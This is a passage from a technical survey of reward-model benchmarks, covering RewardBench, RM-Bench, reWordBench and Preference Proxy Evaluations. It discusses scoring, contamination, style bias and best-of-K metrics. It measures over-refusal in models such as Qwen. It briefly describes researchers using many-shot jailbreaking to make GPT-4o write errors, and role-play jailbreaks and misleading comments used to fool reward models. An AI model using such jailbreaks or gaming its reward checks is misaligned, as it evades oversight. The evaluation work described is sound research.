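
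Within each of Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, every pair is supposed to count equally. In Reasoning, mathematics and code each count for half, although code has more than twice as many pairs. As a result, one Chat pair moves the final score about five and a half times as much as one code pair.

The published Safety averages don't quite follow this rule. XSTest contributes 154 prompts that a model should refuse and 250 that it should answer, but the averages for ArmoRM, UltraRM-13b and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat match a calculation with those counts swapped. The swap favours models that refuse too readily. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat prefers the helpful answer to only 41.6% of the harmless prompts, yet its published Safety score is 76.3%. The correct counts would lower it to 71.2%. They would raise the score of UltraRM-13b, which refuses too rarely, from 54.3% to 58.0%.

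### The older preference test sets

Prior Sets contains four collections:

- 6,192 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, the only multi-turn conversations in the benchmark;
- 221 from Anthropic's HHH set, which stands for helpful, honest and harmless;
- 1,741 from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), filtered to keep pairs with a wider gap between their ratings;
- 9,000 comparisons of summaries from OpenAI.

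Each collection counts for a quarter of the section despite the difference in size.

Lambert and colleagues report scores for the same reward models on both kinds of data. The first column of figures below gives each model's average score across the four main sections.

| Reward model | Main sections (%) | Helpfulness (%) | HHH (%) | SHP (%) | Summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 90.8 | 69.7 | 87.8 | 74.7 | 65.0 |
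| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 86.0 | 79.7 | 62.3 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 82.7 | 66.4 | 87.3 | 67.1 | 64.6 |
| StableLM-2-12B-Chat (DPO) | 81.0 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 37.4 | 56.2 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 79.8 | 72.0 | 87.8 | 80.9 | 60.5 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-70B (DPO) | 79.0 | 51.6 | 58.4 | 45.4 | 55.8 |

ArmoRM averages 74.3% across the older sets, 16.5 points below its average on the main sections. Unclear labels are the obvious explanation. The 60% to 70% ceiling on such data can only be approximate, because one small reward model reaches 75.7% on the helpfulness data and another reaches 76.7% on the summaries.

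Such results put a rough limit on how much of the shortfall the labels can explain. High scores that some model achieved on each set (75.7% on helpfulness, 91.4% on HHH, 80.9% on SHP and 76.7% on summaries) average 81.2%, which is attainable if those models had not seen the test pairs in training. ArmoRM falls 25.7 points short of a perfect score on the older sets, so at least 6.9 of those points reflect preferences that it failed to learn, and at most 18.8 reflect the labels. Unclear labels could still account for the whole 16.5-point gap, though the scores set no lower limit on the labels' share.

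The DPO models' scores need another explanation. StableLM-2-12B-Chat beats RM-Mistral-7B on the main sections, yet agrees with only 37.4% of the SHP labels. Random labelling errors can pull a model's accuracy towards 50% but not below it, and with 1,741 pairs, chance can't explain a score that low either. Something in the SHP data must lead the model to prefer the losing answer, but Lambert and colleagues don't establish what it is.

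A model that scores high on one of the older sets can score poorly on others. A small model from the OpenAssistant project gets 76.7% on summaries but only 33.8% on SHP and 22.8% on Chat Hard. It may have learned the habits of one group of annotators.

### Scores from 2024 to 2025

Parts of RewardBench were close to solved from the start. In the 2024 paper, FsfairX got 99.4% on Chat, missing two of the 358 pairs, and one version of GPT-4 Turbo got 99.4% on the Python pairs. Models had much more room to improve on Chat Hard, where ArmoRM got 76.8%.

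The room for improvement on RewardBench shrank within months. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes two reward models from the company Skywork AI. The larger one led the leaderboard in October 2024.

| Date | Reward model | Average of main sections (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 90.8 |
| October 2024 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 |
| October 2024 | The same model, retrained on cleaned data | 94.3 |
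| Before July 2025 | Previous best | 95.1 |
| July 2025 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.8 |

The three-point rise from ArmoRM to the first Skywork model came entirely from Chat Hard, where the new model scored 91.4%. It scored slightly lower than ArmoRM on each of the other three sections. The gain seems to come from the training data. When Liu and colleagues trained the same Gemma model on an older mixture of 700,000 pairs, it scored only 71.7% on Chat Hard. Their own set has about 82,000 pairs, and roughly a tenth of them come from OffsetBias, a dataset whose rejected answers look well made but contain specific errors. Chat Hard's adversarial pairs are built in much the same way. The new model outscored ArmoRM even though ArmoRM chose the labels for nearly three-quarters of the new model's training set.

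Liu and colleagues also trained versions on further refined data. These versions scored 96.8% and 95.5%, but the team did not release them. They wrote that they couldn't tell whether such scores reflected better reward models or overfitting to the benchmark.

The 2025 figures come from Wang's (2025) blog post *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, which describes RewardBench as already saturated before the last jump. At 97.8%, a model disagrees with about one label in 45, and some of those labels may be wrong, as with the Amazon question. Further gains would be weak evidence of improvement unless someone rechecks the pairs that the best models miss. By then, Malik and colleagues had published RewardBench 2, a harder successor with new human-written prompts.

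### Training data that overlaps with the test

In October 2024 the RewardBench team found that Skywork's public training data shared prompts with the benchmark. Nathan Lambert published the matches on GitHub in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. His script found that 673 RewardBench prompts, more than a fifth of the total, shared a run of at least seven words with the training data. Of these, 530 were in the Reasoning category, including 233 of the 447 mathematics prompts.

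Nobody seems to have copied the benchmark deliberately. The source was Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset for which Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B was given an empty chat template and wrote both the user's requests and the replies. Lambert thinks Meta had probably trained Llama on some of the same prompts and the model reproduced them from memory. Some LLMBar prompts had also originally come from popular training sets. Such overlap is common. A list that Malik last updated on 9 October 2024 has 65 matches with HelpSteer2, a human-labelled dataset, and Liu and colleagues found 800 matched RewardBench prompts in the older 700,000-pair mixture.

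Skywork released a cleaned version without the matching Magpie Ultra pairs. This reduced the number of overlapping training prompts from 5,402 to 445, but 460 RewardBench prompts still had a match in the data. Retraining on the cleaned set should have lowered the scores if the overlap had inflated them, but they rose from 92.5% to 93.1% for the smaller model and from 93.8% to 94.3% for the larger one. Reasoning, where most of the matches were, improved by 0.5 and 2.0 points. Removing the remaining matches made almost no further difference.

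The overall changes are small enough to be chance, and the retraining used a validation set to decide when to stop, which the description of the first round doesn't mention. Still, the results don't suggest that the shared prompts helped. One likely reason is that Llama had written new answers to those prompts and ArmoRM had chosen between them, so the training data didn't necessarily show which RewardBench answer was right. The 700,000-pair mixture also suggests that the overlap didn't help, since it has more matches than Skywork's data but produced weaker models. Liu and colleagues suspect that the removed pairs reflected preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's, but they did not test this.

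The 2025 Skywork model is harder to assess because its training data is private. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a series of reward models trained on 26 million curated pairs. The model that scored 97.8% is an experimental version trained on more pairs. Wang looked for indirect evidence of overfitting in another benchmark, JudgeBench. Its 154 knowledge questions end with an unusual instruction to repeat the letter of the answer five times, for instance "KKKKK". Removing the instruction and the repeated letters doesn't change the question or its correct answer, so a reward model that judges the content should score about the same.

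| Reward model | Original (%) | Without the repeated letters (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40M | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| 2024, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| 2024, Llama 3.1 8B, cleaned data | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The experimental model lost more than twice as much as any of the others and fell below the version trained on less data. Wang concludes that it is overfitted to these JudgeBench questions, possibly through contamination, but doesn't call that proven. The test covers few questions and doesn't involve RewardBench itself, but it shows why matching runs of words, as Lambert's script did, is a limited safeguard. Such a filter can miss a paraphrased question or a multiple-choice question with its options shuffled. Wang proposes keeping some test data private and labelling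 each leaderboard entry by how much its developers disclose.

### The argument over clear-cut pairs

Lambert and colleagues argue that if one answer is better for a factual or plainly visible reason, a good reward model should choose it every time. Clear pairs also separate models better, with scores on the RewardBench subsets covering a much wider range than scores on the older sets. The subset scores can also reveal specific faults, such as Qwen's needless refusals or Starling's tendency to choose polished answers that address the wrong question.

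The objection to these pairs is that a planted error, or an answer from a far weaker model, may be unlike anything a reward model has to score when it is used to train a policy. It then compares answers from that one policy, which resemble one another. In RewardBench, the chosen and rejected answers often come from different sources, so a reward model can sometimes pick the chosen answer by recognising its source.

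The mathematics pairs give the clearest sign of this. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, gets 95.1% of them right, while GPT-4 Turbo gets 67.3%. On the Python pairs, where both solutions look alike, the small model falls to 59.1% and GPT-4 Turbo gets 99.4%. The small model probably prefers the way people write solutions to the way GPT-4 does, which is the right preference on every mathematics pair, rather than being better at checking mathematics. Another small reward model gets 4.3%, as expected if it has the opposite preference. Lambert and colleagues warn that the format of the Reasoning pairs may contain misleading cues.

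This objection is weaker for the code pairs, where a single wrong token can separate the answers, and for LLMBar, where surface cues usually favor the wrong answer. A policy could plausibly learn to write polished replies that miss the question if its reward model scores them higher. But adversarial pairs are no longer unfamiliar once training sets contain thousands of similar ones, so Skywork's 91.4% on Chat Hard could mean either that the model checks answers against instructions more carefully or that it has learned to recognize planted errors. Lambert and colleagues left it to later experiments to test whether RewardBench scores predict the quality of policies trained with these models.

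## RM-Bench: difficulty set by style and small errors

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) takes a right and a wrong answer to each prompt and varies the style of both. On its chat pairs, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 picks the right answer 93.3% of the time when that answer is the longer or more heavily formatted of the two, but only 18.6% of the time when it is the plainer one. The same model is almost perfect on the Chat pairs in the earlier RewardBench.

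### Where the mistakes come from

RM-Bench covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. In most of the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes both answers in a pair, so a reward model can't pick the better answer by recognising which one came from a stronger model, as it sometimes could in RewardBench.

Only the Chat errors were inserted deliberately. Liu and colleagues selected 519 AlpacaEval prompts that depend on factual knowledge, had GPT-4o answer them, and then had it insert an error into each answer. To get it to do this, they used many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of the unwanted behaviour until the model produces it too. In one of their 23 examples, the error is that the human knee has a third cruciate ligament. Human annotators then removed every prompt whose original answer had an error or whose altered answer had none, which left 183 prompts.

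For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled several GPT-4o answers to each problem and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed, so the errors are GPT-4o's own. One coding problem is to write a function that rounds a number to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero. The failed solution uses Python's built-in rounding function, which rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 14.5 becomes 14 instead of 15.

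The safety section follows RewardBench's design, with 284 harmful prompts and 157 that only sound harmful. The wrong answers to the harmful prompts come from an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B, so here the right and wrong answers come from different models. The differences are also less subtle than in the other sections, since few judges would struggle to tell a refusal from a plan for robbing a bank.

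(The size of the Chat domain is uncertain. The paper's table of statistics lists 129 prompts, as does *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a training method. But the paper's Chat percentages match whole numbers of wins only if there were 183. Newer Chat scores may therefore rest on fewer prompts than the original ones.)

### Nine comparisons per prompt

GPT-4o normally writes detailed answers in Markdown, with headings, bold text and lists. Liu and colleagues had it strip the formatting to produce a plain version, then summarise that version into a concise one. The correct Chat answers average 423 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Markdown, 351 in plain text and 40 in the concise version. Chatbot Arena's style-controlled rankings also adjust for length and Markdown.

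Each prompt has three right answers and three wrong ones, and the reward model has to rank every right answer above every wrong one. The easy score averages the three comparisons in which the right answer has the more elaborate style, the normal score averages the three in which the styles match, and the hard score averages the three in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

Consider an invented reward model that likes long, formatted answers. On average it gives 1 point for being right, 2 points for detail and 1 more for Markdown, and individual scores vary enough for its win rates to follow the Bradley-Terry curve. It would produce this table:

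| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, concise** | 73% (normal) | 27% (hard) | 12% (hard) |
| **Right, detailed** | 95% (easy) | 73% (normal) | 50% (hard) |
| **Right, detailed with Markdown** | 98% (easy) | 88% (easy) | 73% (normal) |

The reward model scores 94% on easy comparisons, 73% on normal ones and 30% on hard ones, and the hard score is well below chance. Its average is 66%. A reward model that ignored style and spotted the mistake 66% of the time would have the same average, so the average alone is not enough to distinguish style bias from weak error detection.

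The table also makes it possible to recognize a reward model that ignores content. Suppose a model ranks detailed answers above concise ones 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. It then ranks the right answer first in 90% of the comparisons where that answer is the detailed one, and in 10% of those where it is the concise one. Every easy cell has a matching hard cell with the styles swapped, so the easy and hard scores of a model that judges only style add up to 100%, and its normal score is 50%. A sum well above 100% means that correctness affects the model's rankings.

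Answers matched in style can still differ in length. In Chat, the wrong answers average 406 tokens in plain text and 489 in Markdown, about 16% more than the right ones. A reward model that favors longer answers therefore loses some accuracy even on the normal Chat comparisons. In mathematics and code, right and wrong answers are nearly equal in length.

### The 2024 results

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the smaller of Skywork AI's two 2024 models, had the best overall average of the nearly 40 reward models in the paper.

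| Domain | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 | 69.5 |
| Mathematics | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 | 60.6 |
| Code | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 | 54.5 |
| Safety | 97.7 | 96.1 | 93.4 | 95.7 |
| All, equally weighted | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |

Liu and colleagues highlight the hard score of 46.6%, which is slightly worse than guessing. Safety raises that score because the model has nearly solved it at every level; without safety, the hard score would be 31%. In code, the easy and hard scores add up to only 107%, so the model does little more than rank by style, and it has trouble finding the bug even when the styles match.

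Some reward models come even closer to scoring style alone. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on Chatbot Arena votes from 2023 scores 87.0% on easy, 54.2% on normal and 15.5% on hard comparisons. A reward model built the same way on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data scores 69.2%, 61.4% and 49.7%, which suggests that much of the style bias comes from the training data. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) deliberately produced this bias by training an ordinary reward model on data skewed towards formatted answers. The model then preferred answers with bold text 89.0% of the time and answers with lists 92.5% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

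A reward model can also be biased against elaborate answers. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model trained with DPO, scores 69.4% on hard comparisons and only 57.5% on easy ones. On harmful prompts, it ranks the refusal first in 95.7% of hard comparisons and 46.7% of easy ones, so it apparently scores a refusal lower for being long and formatted. The hard comparisons are hard only for a reward model that favors elaborate answers. A bias against such answers inflates the hard score, and the only sign of it is a low easy score.

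On four datasets, DPO models score 2.0 to 5.3 points higher than ordinary reward models trained on the same preference data. This lead depends on dividing each answer's probability by its probability under the starting model. Without that step, DPO models fall behind on all four datasets. A plausible reason is that every extra word lowers an answer's raw probability, whatever its quality, and the division cancels much of this effect.

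Another possible remedy is to score correctness and verbosity separately, as Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward does. Liu and colleagues plotted the two scores and found that the correctness score clearly separated right from wrong answers only in Safety. Right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in mathematics and code, where keeping length out of the correctness score is little use if the model can't detect the mistake.

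### Scores since 2024

Much of the later work uses generative reward models that generate reasoning before giving a verdict. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that first lists the differences between two answers and sorts them into material ones, such as a wrong fact, and immaterial ones, such as length. It then writes its criteria from the material differences. The 8-billion-parameter version scores 76.1% on RM-Bench, the highest in the paper's comparison.

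| Domain | Best in the 2024 paper (%) | Best in the RIGHTDIFF comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 78.6 (SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct) | 73.1 (RIGHTDIFF-Qwen3-8B) |
| Mathematics | 71.4 (InternLM2-7B-Reward) | 86.4 (JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B) |
| Code | 59.4 (Nemotron-340B-Reward) | 66.6 (RubricARROW-Qwen3-8B) |
| Safety | 95.7 (Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B) | 92.6 (RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) |
| Overall | 70.1 (Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B) | 76.1 (RIGHTDIFF-Qwen3-8B) |

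Reasoning helps most in mathematics, where the model can work out the answer itself. It helps less with a false statement about history or physics, which the model has to know is false, and JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B scores only 54.2% on Chat.

Chen and colleagues claim to surpass all open-source reward models, but their comparison leaves out the 32-billion-parameter model from Song and colleagues, which scored 79.6%, and Skywork's. They also give no separate easy, normal and hard scores. The newer models might be less biased towards style or better at finding errors, and the published averages fit either explanation.

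### Rewording a pair without changing the winner

RM-Bench gives one answer a stylistic advantage over the other. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) mostly alters both answers in the same way and checks whether the reward model still ranks them as before. It applies 28 transformations to pairs from RewardBench, including paraphrases, typos, irrelevant text and tricks aimed at code, mathematics or safety. The paper tests ten of the reward models ranked highest on the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024.

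The next table gives accuracy before and after some of these changes for two ordinary reward models and one generative model. The starting accuracy varies because each change applies to only some of the pairs.

| Transformation | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (%) | InternLM2-20B-Reward (%) | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors from neighbouring keys | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 92 → 90 |
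| Paraphrase of prompt and answers | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
| Final-answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
| "# bad" after each correct line, "# good" after each buggy one | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |
| A role-play jailbreak around the prompt (safety) | 91 → 90 | 87 → 32 | 92 → 89 |

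A tiny reward model had outscored GPT-4 Turbo on RewardBench's mathematics pairs. In all of those pairs, the right answer puts its result in a LaTeX box and the wrong answer puts it under an "# Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the Skywork model's score dropped by 23 points, so it had been picking some right answers by their format. InternLM2's score did not drop, which shows that a reward model can do well on these pairs without that cue.

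The comments in the code pairs don't affect what the program does, but a reader might reasonably mark down code labelled "bad" on every line. When Wu and colleagues added "# bad" to both solutions, however, all three models in the table stayed within two points of their original accuracy, so the errors come from the misleading contrast between the labels. The paraphrase figures need more caution because a language model wrote the paraphrases and the researchers checked only a small number by hand. If a paraphrase fixes the flaw in a rejected answer, a reward model can be marked wrong without having misjudged the pair.

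The ordinary reward model with the highest original accuracy loses first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

Wu and colleagues then trained a sturdier reward model by penalising it for scoring an answer $y$ differently from its paraphrase $\tilde{y}$. With $s$ as the human rating, the loss is

$$\left(r(x,y)-s\right)^2 + \alpha\left(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y})\right)^2$$

where $\alpha$, set to 10, controls how much consistency matters. On Chat Hard, the new model scored 66.4% on the original pairs and 57.7% on the transformed ones, against 70.6% and 54.1% for a model with standard training. Someone choosing between them on RewardBench alone would have picked the more brittle one. The improvement extended to changes quite unlike paraphrasing, although on Safety the standard model stayed ahead even after the transformations.

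### When readers want the formatting

People often have good reasons to prefer a longer or better-formatted answer, so style is not always a distraction. A table makes it easier to compare five phones, and a beginner may need steps that an expert would skip. Removing a reward model's bias towards longer answers can therefore remove a useful signal. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments by Bu and colleagues in which two different remedies for length bias lowered overall agreement with human preferences. Both more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

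RM-Bench largely avoids the objection because none of its labels depends on style. The rejected answer gets a fact wrong, fails a test, or mishandles a safety question. A reward model that gives higher scores to Markdown can still get full marks, as long as this preference never outweighs correctness. The benchmark has three correct answers to every prompt but doesn't compare them with one another, because which is best is a matter of taste.

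This defence works best for code and mathematics. In Chat, a hard comparison may pair a correct 40-token summary with an explanation of nearly 500 tokens that contains one mistake. In the paper's example, the wrong answers say that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum entanglement, when the right term is superposition. A reader new to the topic might still learn more from the long wrong answer than from the one-sentence right one. Under the benchmark's labels, a factual error outweighs any amount of useful detail. That is a sensible rule for a reward model, but not every reader would apply it. A summary of a wrong answer can also leave out the planted error, and the human checking that the paper describes in detail was done before GPT-4o rewrote the answers. Some of the Chat items may therefore be ambiguous rather than difficult.

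*One Bias After Another* (2026) tests how style affects the scores of two correct answers to a mathematics problem, one minimal and one padded to an average of 477 words. Its standard is that length alone shouldn't change the score when correctness is the same. By that standard, some leading reward models now overcorrect and penalise long answers. A hard score would hide this fault, as it does for SOLAR. A newer test in *BiasReducer* (2026) might hide it too. That test collects 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people voted against the longer or more heavily formatted answer, so a reward model that always chose the plainer answer would do very well. Detecting the fault would require a matching set of pairs in which people voted for the longer answer.

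Surface features other than length and Markdown also matter. Liu and colleagues noticed a reward model that favoured code with no explanation, a preference their style categories don't cover. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also counts paragraph breaks and exclamation marks, because a reward model may score an answer higher for opening with "Sure!".

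## Preference Proxy Evaluations: crowd votes beside checkable answers

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), released in October 2024, was introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). It uses ordinary answers from language models to keep the pairs close to those in a reward model's training, whereas RM-Bench controls the style of its answers and, in chat, plants errors in them. PPE's labels come from votes by members of the public and from programs that check whether an answer is correct. This effectively makes it two benchmarks, and developers usually report a score for each.

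### The votes

Chatbot Arena users compare answers from two unnamed models and either vote for one or declare a tie. Frick and colleagues drew 50,000 of these comparisons between 20 popular models, weighting the draw so that each model appeared about equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, then sampled 16,038 comparisons from the rest. All 20 models had been through some form of RLHF, which the researchers expected to make their answers harder to tell apart. Just over half of the prompts are in English, and the others cover more than 120 languages.

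Each battle has one vote. Nobody else judged the same pair, so a vote that most people would disagree with looks exactly like any other. (The paper attributes the votes to 6,120 people. An appendix gives the same number for the 12,190 votes in a separate training experiment, where it fits the stated average of 1.99 votes per person, so the true number behind the 16,038 votes may be different.)

### The checkable answers

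The other half reuses five existing test sets:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on general knowledge;
- GPQA, multiple-choice science questions at graduate level;
- MATH, mathematics problems;
- MBPP-Plus, short Python programs;
- IFEval, instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit.

Four language models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini) each answered up to 500 prompts from every set, 32 times per prompt, and a program marked each answer right or wrong. Each group of 32 answers comes from a single model, so a reward model can't score better by identifying which model wrote an answer. The wrong answers also contain mistakes that the model really makes.

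The researchers changed the MBPP-Plus prompts to ask for comments explaining each part of the code, because without them the programs from some models were almost identical. For MATH, they replaced text matching with a symbolic solver, so that 7/4 and 1¾ both count as right.

The researchers then dropped prompts whose 32 answers were all right or all wrong, since these give a reward model nothing to choose between. They also dropped prompts with fewer than 10% or more than 90% right answers, which left those with 4 to 28 right answers out of 32. They made exceptions where a test set offered few options. The upper limit removes prompts that are too easy, and the lower one is meant to guard against lucky guesses. On a question with ten options, blind guessing gets about three answers in 32 right, but the reasoning in those answers doesn't support them, so a reward model could reasonably score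 them low.

The filter works less well for GPQA, which has four options per question. Random guessing gets about eight of 32 answers right, well within the filter's limits. This may be one reason no reward model or judge in the paper gets more than 63% of the GPQA pairs right.

After filtering, the researchers took up to 128 prompts per model from each test set, totaling 2,555 prompts and 81,760 answers. They sampled prompts randomly and separately for each model, so a question can appear more than once with different models' answers. The filter also makes the benchmark specific to these four models, because a problem that Llama 3 8B solved half the time may be trivial for a current policy, which will make different kinds of mistakes.

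### From single votes to a ranking of models

Pairwise accuracy on the votes excludes battles that the voter called a tie. Because PPE records which model wrote each answer, it can also test whether a reward model ranks the 20 models correctly overall.

One such test uses a win-rate matrix, in which the entry $W_{ij}$ is the share of battles between models $i$ and $j$ that the reward model awards to $i$. Frick and colleagues build the same matrix from human votes and compute the Pearson correlation between the two matrices for each row, which holds one model's results against each of the others. A correlation of 1 would mean that the reward model's win rates rise and fall in exact proportion to the human ones. The 20 models form 190 pairs with about 84 battles each, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5.5 points. Even an excellent reward model would therefore fall short of 1.

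A coarser test ranks the 20 models and compares the ranking with the human one. With $d_i$ as the difference between model $i$'s two positions, $C$ as the number of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ as the number they put in opposite orders, the two usual measures are

$$\text{Spearman} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{20\,(20^2-1)} \qquad\qquad \text{Kendall} = \frac{C-D}{190}$$

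Three further metrics concern confidence. Separability, for example, measures how often the reward model's results distinguish two models beyond the margin of error, whether or not it ranks them correctly. The paper's Brier score also concerns which model is better, so it isn't comparable with a Brier score computed on individual pairs.

The next table shows how far these measures can diverge. Its last column follows from the published Kendall correlations.

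| Evaluator | Accuracy on single votes (%) | Win-rate matrix correlation | Spearman rank correlation | Model pairs in the wrong order (of 190) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of judge models | 68.6 | 0.82 | 0.965 | 12 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 0.81 | 0.932 | 17 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 0.68 | 0.761 | 41 |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 59.8 | 0.32 | 0.335 | 67 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 0.70 | 0.955 | 15 |

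The ensemble has the highest accuracy in the paper, yet it disagrees with nearly a third of the voters. It ranks the models in almost the same order as the human voters do, with a typical model about one and a half places off. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has the lowest accuracy, not far above chance, but ranks the models nearly as well as the ensemble.

### How averaging cancels noise

Suppose users compare models $A$ and $B$ on 100 prompts and prefer $A$'s answer on 60 of them. Three invented judges read the same answers:

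| Judge | Picks $A$ where users prefer $A$ (60 prompts) | Picks $A$ where users prefer $B$ (40 prompts) | Accuracy (%) | $A$'s win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 36 | 16 | 60 | 52 |
| Biased towards $B$'s style | 30 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| Always picks $A$ | 60 | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The noisy judge is wrong on 40% of the prompts, whichever model the users preferred. Its mistakes in $A$'s favour partly cancel its mistakes in $B$'s, and $A$ still comes out ahead. In general, if a judge matches each vote with probability $q$ regardless of which model won it, a true win rate $W$ becomes

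$$W' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2q-1)\left(W - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

This pulls every win rate towards 50% but keeps their order as long as $q$ is above one half. More prompts can make up for a less accurate judge. On 100 prompts, the standard error is 5 points, so a win rate of 52% can't be distinguished from 50%. On 2,500 prompts, the standard error is 1 point, so 52% is two standard errors above 50%. PPE has about 1,600 battles per model.

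Bias doesn't cancel out as prompts are added. The second judge matches more votes than the noisy one but ranks the models in the wrong order, and more prompts would only make that order look more certain. NaiveVerbosityModel, a baseline that favours longer answers, is biased in this way. It matches 59.8% of the votes because voters often choose the longer answer too, but it overrates every model that writes at length. On the battles that the shorter answer won, its accuracy is 6.1% and its ranking of the models is almost exactly reversed, with a Spearman correlation of −0.99.

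The last judge always picks $A$, the stronger model, regardless of the answers, which is enough for a perfect ranking. A reward model could come close to this by recognising the style of strong models, and something similar may explain the Skywork result. With 56.6% accuracy, purely random errors would shrink a 60% win rate to 51.3%, which is hard to distinguish from 50% with 1,600 battles. Skywork's ranking looks too accurate for its errors to be purely random, so the model probably picks the stronger model more reliably than it picks the answer a particular voter liked.

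Ranking agreement therefore matters most to someone using a reward model to compare chatbots. In training, each score affects the policy separately, so errors have less chance to average out. Frick and colleagues trained nine policies with different reward models to find out which metric predicts the result of training.

### Best-of-K curves

For the checkable half, the researchers drew five pairs of one right and one wrong answer from each prompt's 32 answers and measured pairwise accuracy. This is the only metric they could apply to models used as judges, since comparing all 32 answers with one another would take too many calls.

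Reward models also get a best-of-K curve. ($K$ is the number of answers drawn, elsewhere called $N$.) For a random sample $S_K$ of $K$ answers, let $g(s)$ be 1 if answer $s$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The height of the curve is

$$\mathbb{E}_{S_K}\left[g\left(\arg\max_{s \in S_K} r(x,s)\right)\right]$$

or the probability that the reward model's favourite is right. Unlike best-of-N accuracy on RMB or RewardBench 2, the sample may contain several right answers or none.

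Suppose a reward model scores 8 right answers and 24 wrong ones to the same prompt. It gives one wrong answer the highest score but ranks all 8 right answers above the other 23 wrong ones.

| Answers sampled | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reward model (%) | 25 | 44 | 70 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| One wrong favourite (%) | 25 | 43 | 63 | 70 | 50 | 0 |
| Random scores (%) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

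The flawed reward model orders 184 of the 192 possible right-wrong pairs correctly, an accuracy of 96%. Yet its curve falls after eight answers, because a larger sample is more likely to contain the one wrong answer it overrates. With all 32 answers in the sample, it always picks that wrong answer. Researchers call this over-optimisation, where stronger selection for a high score finds more answers that score well because of the reward model's errors. Frick and colleagues report that sampling 32 answers moves the output about as far from the original policy as PPO training would, so the right-hand end of the curve matters most to anyone planning to train.

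Preference Proxy Evaluations summarises each curve with its highest point, its final value at $K = 32$, and an error term. Because each answer is either right or wrong, the error term amounts to the share of samples in which the reward model missed an available right answer, averaged over all values of $K$. With answers from GPT-4o mini, NaiveVerbosityModel peaks at 55.4% and ends at 42.5%. Athene-RM-70B also falls, from 67.8% to 62.9%.

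*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example of accuracy that keeps rising with more candidates. Its reward model, DRM-Multi-8B, samples several possible scores for each answer instead of computing one. Averaged over the five test sets, it picks a right answer 51.2% of the time from two candidates, 56.2% from eight and 57.6% from 32, so most of the gain comes by eight candidates. When it skipped the 30% of prompts on which its top choice was least certain, its accuracy rose from 50.8% to 57.0% on MATH and from 44.7% to 48.3% on GPQA. These prompts all have checkable answers, so a reward model's uncertainty here mostly reflects how difficult the prompt is.

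The remaining metric is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Lowering the score threshold for accepting an answer lets in more right answers but also more wrong ones, and the ROC curve plots one rate against the other. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for random scores. Raw scores aren't comparable across prompts, so Frick and colleagues first rescale each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1. One extreme score can then squeeze the other 31 together, which doesn't affect pairwise accuracy but can affect the area.

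### Two reward models on both halves

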